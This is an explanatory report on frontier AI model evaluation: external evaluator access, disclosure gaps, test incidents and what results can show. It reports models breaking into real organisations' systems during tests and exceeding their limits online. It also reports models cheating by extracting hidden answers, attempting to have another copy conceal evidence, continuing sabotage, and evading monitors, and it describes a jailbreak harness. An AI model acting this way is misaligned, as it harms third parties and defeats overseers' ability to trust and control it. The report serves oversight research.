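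Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in programming and computer use without the product's extra safeguards. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This result is useful for understanding the model, but it exaggerates how much help a malicious customer would get from the product.

"Without safeguards" can also mean different things. It can refer to a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. In many of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, it means that the model keeps that training and only the external filters and monitors are missing. The company's reporting on its influence-campaign test of Opus 5 is informative because it gives results for both the helpful-only and the fully trained versions. The fully trained version refused the tasks, but the helpful-only version fell well short of running an operation autonomously,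 so readers can tell that the refusals did not conceal a strong capability.

### Pressure on the result

A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to pay for new safeguards or postpone a launch. Its own employees choose the tests, interpret the findings and decide when a test is no longer useful.

Anthropic's DNA-screening test shows how much discretion developers have when they review their own models. In the July card for Opus 5, a model reached the "high concern" level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, a model had to meet all five grading criteria for all 10 pathogens on all methods. Anthropic also plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. In another test, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one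 of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both doubts may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have examined a reassuring result as closely.

Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain some of Anthropic's decisions. The company discarded training that had already used three days of computing, and held back Mythos Preview when its own rules allowed a release. These decisions suggest that staff can persuade management to slow down. But they were choices by one company's management, which could choose differently next time.

 

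Weak elicitation is easy to miss because a low score looks reassuring and staff under a deadline have little reason to look for the mistake. In April, Anthropic disclosed that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. It added that its judgements increasingly depend on subjective evidence, such as staff impressions, because the models now reach the maximum score on many of its objectively scored tests.

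Even routine details of a test can change which model scores higher. On the original version of the virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. The company considers such differences meaningless for CB-1, which seems right, and the reversal is a reason to distrust any ranking that depends on a few hundredths of a point. Human judgement varies more. Of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4 for usefulness.

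### What the published reports leave out

Outsiders mostly learn about internal tests from system cards. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) assessed the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of what a report on chemical and biological tests should contain. McCaslin was also the lead author of STREAM. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and all three authors then settled the disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

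Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and only 8 of those were met in full. No report met the other 7. None included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a description of the evidence that would disprove its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Individual tests were reported even less fully. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partly, OpenAI's met 11 of 20, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

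An example from Reed and colleagues shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, suggesting no progress, but it had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later used the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone reading only OpenAI's report would have missed this real improvement, though SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the report came out. Google DeepMind left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

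Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, so their results probably overstate how open the industry is. They also measured disclosure, and a fully documented test can still be poor. All three reports predate the checklist. Practice has since improved in places, but gaps remain. For the RNA test on Opus 5, Anthropic gave the time limit, token budget, hardware and number of attempts. But the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

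### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were supposed to find hidden information on a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by then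 had not noticed anything.

Anthropic's account became less favourable to the company as the investigation went on. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later it also blamed two alignment problems: the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates to January. The first search had missed the relevant records, and staff came across them in August, some seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for an outside review by METR. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

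Meta disclosed its own case in early August. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed an outside company. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model exploited a security flaw in a third-party service, much as other companies' models had.

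Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests after the July discovery and restarted them with more layers of protection. Before the pause, it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration to contain models, and had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the test records afterwards. It now checks the isolation of test environments, gives models explicit limits, and uses a monitor that can block an action and end the test. It asked outside partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt similar practices.

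In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and had worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and their impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Customers' agents do use the internet, so until the suspension ends, staff have to judge from offline tests how a model will behave online.

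## Access for external researchers and evaluators

What outsiders can learn about a model depends on the access its developer gives them. An evaluator with a version that never refuses can measure what the model would do for someone who got past its safeguards, which a customer with an ordinary account cannot do.

Outsiders also have different aims. Some researchers choose their own questions and follow up whatever looks odd. Evaluators usually investigate a question they have agreed on with the developer, such as whether the model can break into a well-defended network. Exploration is better for finding problems that nobody had thought of, but finding nothing is weak evidence of safety, because there may be no record of what the researcher tried or how hard. An agreed test produces a success rate under known conditions, which readers can compare with the previous model's rate, but it gives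 no information about anything else. Exploratory researchers mostly need lasting access to the same version of a model and freedom to publish, while evaluators need versions without safeguards and enough time before release.

In early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic let a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. The team, which later became METR, examined whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves to new computers, and concluded that they could not. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on examples of the team's choosing) and did not get the final version before release. In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, complained that developers were still hardly using outside evaluators. METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. Outside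 testing is now much more common, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment evaluations by both the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The debate is now about how much access evaluators should get.

### What each kind of access makes possible

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for the debate over external access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). They divide access into three parts: access to the model, information about the model, and time. Access to the model has three levels. Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to retrain it. White-box access lets testers read and change the internal workings in full.

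| Depth | What the developer provides | Test it makes possible | What stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | API before release | Searching for dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks while the developer can still act | Any danger, until the public has the model |
| Black-box | Helpful-only version, with filters off | Measuring the model's full capability | Abilities behind the refusals |
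| Black-box | Raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer) | Telling a refusal or deliberate underperformance from real inability | The reason for a low score |
| Grey-box | Log-probabilities | Measuring how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear | Rare answers |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data | Drawing out dormant abilities | What the model could do after someone retrained it |
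| Grey-box | The filters' responses to each request | Finding which layer of protection stopped a request | Weak layers behind a strong one |
| White-box | Activations and gradients | Looking for internal signs of lying, and attacking the model by altering its internal state | Behaviour that none of the testers' prompts happens to trigger |
| White-box | Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Designing new kinds of training to expose hidden behaviour | Behaviour that ordinary fine-tuning does not bring out |

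Activations are the internal values a network computes as it processes a text. Gradients measure how a small change in an input or weight would change the output. A loss function measures the error that training is meant to reduce.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then selects one at random according to those probabilities. A black-box tester sees only the selected tokens. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A model with millions of users would give that answer often, but a tester who asks 1,000 times has only a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, can read the answer's value of ln(0.0001) ≈ −9.2 from a single request. Using log-probabilities this way works only if the tester already knows which answer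 to look for.

The case for white-box access is less certain. Researchers have used white-box methods on models with published weights and found harmful behaviour that testing through prompts missed. But Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried these methods on a closed model, so nobody can yet say how much they would add to evaluations of such models.

Even with black-box access, the choice of versions an evaluator tests can greatly affect what it finds. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the same checkpoint with different safeguards. One version kept the model's trained refusals but had OpenAI's external biological filters switched off. When SecureBio asked it for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, it rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same condition. The versions with full production safeguards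 refused every time, so a tester with only the finished product would not have discovered that customers would be relying almost entirely on the filters. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator might need into four kinds: training data, the set-up in which customers use the model, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. For each kind, they describe three levels of disclosure: minimal, substantial and comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, minimal disclosure could be a set of yes-or-no statements. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial disclosure would add methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and comprehensive disclosure would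 include full reports and transcripts.

Information from the developer helps evaluators choose tests and interpret results. If a model doesn't answer a dangerous question, it may not know the answer, or its system prompt (the text the developer places before every conversation) may include an instruction not to answer. Evaluators who can read the system prompt can check for such an instruction. Figures on how much of the training data concerns virology, for example, help them decide which capabilities to test first. Transcripts of the developer's own tests let evaluators see whether a low score came from a weak model or a broken test.

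The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing benchmarks and try simple attacks, but they can seldom build a new test or repeat a failed one. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November, after 15 working days. Its early findings still led to a repair, which suggests that a short test with well-prepared methods can be useful. During a longer access period, the developer may change the model, so that the evaluators end up describing a version nobody will use.

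The three parts of access can partly compensate for one another. For example, an evaluator short of time can use log-probabilities to get a precise result from fewer samples. But some gaps remain whatever else the developer provides. A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when someone supplies a secret trigger, is very hard to find through an API, even if the evaluator has the whole training dataset.

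Charnock and colleagues combine the parts into three access levels. Level 1 offers black-box access and limited information, which they think may suit minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2 adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning and details of the developer's test methods, for models that are a big jump from the last one. Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal reports, for releases that depend on the outcome of the evaluation. They consider Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. Levels 1 and 2 both require at least 20 business days. Several recent evaluations were too short to meet Level 1, including SecureBio's evaluation and METR's ten days with Claude Opus 5.5.

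### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version with safeguards removed. It also supplied the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up its Codex harness, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR's access to the model was generous but entirely black-box.

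METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn what a hidden set of checks contained. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

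| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success mixes skill at software with skill at exploiting tests. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

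Although its own main measurement had failed, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but its independence is limited because METR relied partly on the developer's evidence in place of its own measurement.

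METR's reasoning about alignment is more open to dispute. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this somewhat reassuring, arguing that if OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating and clumsy concealment, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This holds only if the worse behaviour would be about as visible as the cheating, and a model with a serious plan would have more reason to hide it. METR acknowledges that if future models misbehaved much less, it could become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot show whether a fall in misbehaviour reflects better alignment or better concealment. Finding out would take deep access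 to internal systems, which is one reason for giving some outsiders employee-like access.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its text. The two sides informally understood that the review was about confidentiality, and METR reports that it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. That warning is fair, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would honor the informal understanding if a finding threatened a launch.

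### The UK test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute published a clearer result on 1 December 2026. With help from the security firm SpecterOps, it had built Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. In earlier tests of this kind, the institute had left a weak route for models to find. According to its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had stronger defences and no planted route. The models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They received no help from people beyond being given this goal, and their cyber safeguards were off.

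| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines such as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) refer to the single fastest run, which cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even 78% would be very high against a network that the institute had expected to stay difficult for some time.

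*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the models, drawing on the institute's technical report. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond. One standard Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. However, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved them. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

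Under OpenAI's criteria, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws in many real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the UK institute's result bears on the second criterion. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI rated the model Critical when it released it on 17 November. The institute says its results support that rating for both Astra models.

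The support is strong but incomplete. Because of the configuration mistake, the models in effect started with a foothold in the network, so the test is better evidence about moving through a hardened network than about getting into one. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version. Irregular, another outside evaluator, had also reached a more cautious conclusion about the older model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings may differ only because the targets did, but "hardened" has no agreed measure, and OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on the word.

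An outside test also does little to test an evaluator's independence when it confirms the developer's own warning. OpenAI had already accepted the rating and the burdens that come with it, so it had no obvious reason to dispute the institute's findings. Outside evaluators would make more of a difference if they found that a model was above a threshold when its developer had said it was below.

### The developer's case for limits

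Developers restrict access mainly because thieves could steal the weights, competitors could learn trade secrets, and someone could use an unprotected model to do harm. Technical and contractual remedies address some of these risks better than others.

Theft of the weights is the most serious of the three, but it is a weak argument against most of the access that evaluators want, because none of the three access levels requires the weights to leave the developer's servers. Evaluators can work through an API that returns log-probabilities or even activations, or they can work at the developer's offices. White-box access still carries some risk, because a tester who collects enough activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. A developer can reduce that risk by limiting and logging requests.

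Trade secrets are harder to protect. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone, and an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues point to remedies from other industries, such as document rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and access limited to what each person needs. Non-disclosure agreements also help, but they can give the developer a say over conclusions about risk, as METR's agreement with OpenAI did. An agreement could avoid this by listing the protected facts and leaving the evaluator free to publish any judgement. This would still protect most secrets, though a judgement can occasionally reveal the fact behind it.

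The risk of misuse is greatest with helpful-only versions of a model, which are also among the most useful to evaluators. A contract may deter an evaluator from misusing such a model, but it won't deter a thief who steals the evaluator's password. METR (2026) described in August how close this can come to happening.

In March, a METR researcher without access to sensitive material put an application with a faulty login check on the internet. An attacker got hold of a key to public models and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 in credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at first because its own evaluations use so many tokens that heavy traffic and odd error messages were normal, and because the key had no spending limit.

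In May a more determined group, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database that was meant to hold only harmless data but also contained some outputs from private models. METR took the service down when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw. METR saw no sign that the attackers had found the exposed database.

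METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. Its security before March already included information barriers and a professional certification, so a smaller evaluator would probably have done worse. Developers can reasonably demand good security before they hand over a model without safeguards. But if they demand very strict security, only a few well-funded organisations will be able to test such models, and those few will depend heavily on the developers' goodwill.

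Evaluators can also lose control of the model. On 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving their research systems. CyberScoop reported that models under test, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken "unsanctioned" actions on the internet that the institute described as potentially harmful and directed at real people. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was running without cyber safeguards and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. These accidents justify strict containment rules but not the exclusion of outside evaluators, since OpenAI's in-house testing had already led to the breach of Hugging Face.

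Access also takes up the developer's staff time. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and review drafts in the weeks before a launch, when the company's specialists are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with evaluators and adopting standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch each time.

### Keeping the tests private

Evaluators also have reason to keep their tests confidential. When they run a test through an API, every question passes through the developer's servers. If the developer kept the questions and trained on them, even by accident, its next model could score well using memorised answers, and the evaluator would have trouble distinguishing this from real improvement. A developer that knew which behaviours an evaluator looks for could also train a model to avoid them in the test without fixing the underlying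 problem. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective external evaluation of proprietary systems therefore needs mutual privacy, which protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests.

The simplest way to protect an evaluator's data is for the developer to promise not to retain it. Some API customers, including METR, can use models on these terms, but they have to trust the developer to honour them. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer in which a model and a test can run together while neither owner sees the other's material, would require less trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it had run a certain computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Neither technique is ready for routine use with frontier models. Enclaves still need all the parties to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues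 think privacy tools in general must become more efficient on very large computations.

If a test's questions are secret, nobody outside can check whether they are any good. Reed and colleagues complained that no developer's report included any example questions, and the same complaint would apply to evaluators who keep theirs secret. Publishing a few questions and then retiring them would help, but expert-written questions are expensive, so evaluators are reluctant to give many away. Evaluators also have to hide the answers from the model during the test, as METR learned with GPT-5.6 Sol.

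### Researchers without a contract

METR learned about its exposed database from an independent security researcher, who reported it privately. METR fixed the flaw and paid a bounty. Software companies have handled uninvited researchers this way for years, but people who find flaws in AI models are less protected.

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. A researcher who sends hundreds of forbidden requests to see which ones succeed looks much like a criminal doing the same thing, and the developer may close the account. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen showed that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films. A ban ends the research and can take away a tool the researcher needs for other work. Researchers who depend on one company's models therefore have a reason to avoid embarrassing it.

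The legal risk is harder to estimate. In the United States, researchers worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law, and about a section of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, declined to exempt research on generative AI from that section. It is unclear whether either law covers someone who only types prompts into a chatbot, and a university's lawyers may advise against a project because of that uncertainty alone.

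In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws, though this would not bind public prosecutors. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for that research. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, the paper proposed that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting gives the company more confidence but favours people with institutional ties. An appeal is open to everyone but comes after the research has stopped.

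Researchers may also not know where to report a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers were unaware of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to researchers worried about being banned. Eight coordinated with other organisations, but recipients do not normally pass reports on, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to report it to each company separately.

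FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, has a single form with six required fields and further questions that depend on the type of flaw. The researcher can download the finished report and send it privately, or have the system send it to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases at once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in the consultation. FLARE-AI also gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which only one of the 12 existing systems did. Possessing such material can be illegal whatever the reason, so a researcher who saved an example as evidence could be committing a crime.

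A shared form should save researchers time and help more developers learn of a common flaw. But more people will also know about the flaw before anyone has fixed it, so the choice of recipients needs some care. The form doesn't protect researchers from bans or lawsuits, because only developers and lawmakers can provide that protection.

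## What an evaluation result can and cannot show

The same test result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. A model's failure to break into a simulated network is good evidence that it is weaker than a model that succeeded under the same conditions, but poor evidence that no attacker could use it to break in. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI therefore asks outside evaluators to state which claim their test supports and how they checked for effects that could distort the result.

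### Four kinds of claim

The playbook covers claims that a model can do something, that its safeguards work, and that it outperforms another model. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model will behave well, because nobody yet understands how the choice of harness affects such tests.

| Claim | Suitable test | Most informative result | What the opposite result leaves open |
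|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do a task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget | A genuine success | Better elicitation might have worked |
| The safeguards hold | The strongest attack a realistic adversary could mount | A successful attack, which refutes the claim | A better attack might get through |
| Model A outperforms model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both | A consistent difference | Either might do better in a harness made for it |
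| The model will behave well | Realistic chances to misbehave | Clear misbehaviour, which refutes the claim | The model might act differently elsewhere |

Tuning a harness to one model helps show what that model can do but makes comparisons with other models unfair. Evaluators can compare models fairly by using a shared harness, though it may understate what each model can do. METR uses a shared set-up to measure time horizons. When it added tasks and changed the software that runs them, it re-evaluated models so that changes in the measurement wouldn't be mistaken for changes in the models.

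Safeguard claims go out of date whenever the developer changes the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. The institute had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that inserted the attack pattern and kept it in the conversation from turn to turn. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. The final set-up did block every severe hacking jailbreak that other outside red-teamers had verified in separate campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses those red-teamers found, but much weaker evidence about what experts would find in another six hours.

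### Why failure proves less than success

Capability scores are lower bounds on what a model can do. Success on a task proves that the model can do it, at least under the conditions of the test, but failure may only mean that the tester didn't bring the ability out.

An evaluation can greatly underestimate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited a common type of memory flaw in only 5% of cases. After a project called Naptime gave it a better harness, the same model exploited the flaw in 71% of cases on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

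A model's failure on a test can also become outdated if the developer updates the model but keeps its name. No model had completed Cooling Tower, one of the UK institute AISI's two simulated networks, until AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model's success on a test is also limited evidence of how it would perform in a real attack. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of similar questions from the same source, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that real attackers don't draw their tasks from a test set. Their work may be harder than the test, or they may find routes the evaluators never considered.

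In alignment evaluations, finding misbehaviour is more conclusive than finding none. AISI tested several Claude models for research sabotage and found no unprompted cases. It then tested whether the models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The 7% rate shows that Mythos Preview will sometimes continue sabotage. The zero for Opus 4.7 is encouraging, but AISI has acknowledged that its method might miss a sophisticated model that commits sabotage only when confident of success.

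### What can distort a score

A small token budget lowers a model's score. The gain of up to 59% that OpenAI cites from the UK institute comes from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised performance by a roughly similar amount. Using the larger budget took no technical skill, so an attacker could get the same benefit by paying for more tokens.

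The problem extends beyond hacking. In another study by the institute, across seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Newer models gained the most. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do, and comparing models at a low limit can hide progress. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $1,000 on average, which many criminals could afford.

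Models can also raise their scores by exploiting the way a task is scored, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's playbook cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which first put the model's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR finds and corrects such cases. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, then several people review the flagged runs and decide any new scores.

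This review depends on judgement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate changed so much depending on how METR counted cheating that METR trusted none of the figures. Random error is also large. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is proportionally wider than the correction for GPT-5.4. Adding more tasks would narrow the range but would not remove the bias from undetected cheating.

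Some cheating by models in evaluations probably goes undetected. AISI built an automated monitor to detect cheating in cybersecurity tests and checked it against examples that people had identified, but still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in those tests tried to cheat and that the models' outputs rarely acknowledged it.

Refusals lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. A model that refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and answers 32 of the other 40 correctly scores 32% if the evaluator counts refusals as errors and 80% if the evaluator excludes them. The 80% figure could overstate the model's ability, since the refused questions may be the hardest ones. In SecureBio's tests on human pathology and molecular biology, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, but on those they answered, they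 scored higher than the unreleased model SecureBio was assessing.

Contamination means that the training data included test questions, answers or close variants of them, or that the model can look them up during the test. If a model could solve half of 100 questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 20, it scores 60 instead of 50, from the 20 memorised answers plus half of the other 80. OpenAI recommends using private or new tasks and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it.

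Keeping tasks private only partly solves the problem, because a developer can still train on similar material. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and that many of its tasks had public descriptions. A developer that trained heavily on such contests could raise its model's time horizon without making the model much better at software work in general. METR's current task set is larger, which should reduce the effect of any one type of task.

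Broken tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. In OpenAI's tests of hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for acceptable answers, against 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate text. Fulfilling them didn't violate company policy, so the lower score was not evidence of a decline in safety. The UK institute once misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to complete, which meant that a score of zero would not have been evidence of weak hacking skills. The model under test ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert, and the institute thinks it might have succeeded against weaker defences.

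Testers can find most of these faults by reading enough transcripts. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to find because a model that fails on purpose may produce a transcript much like that of a model that can't do the task. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, therefore gives models a reason to fail and checks whether their scores drop.

### Apollo's sandbagging test

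In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the context indicated that a high score might lead the model's developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. The model scored 99.6% on one variant that gave it a reason to stay below 50%, and 100% on two others. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was its first model not to underperform on any of Apollo's tasks of this kind.

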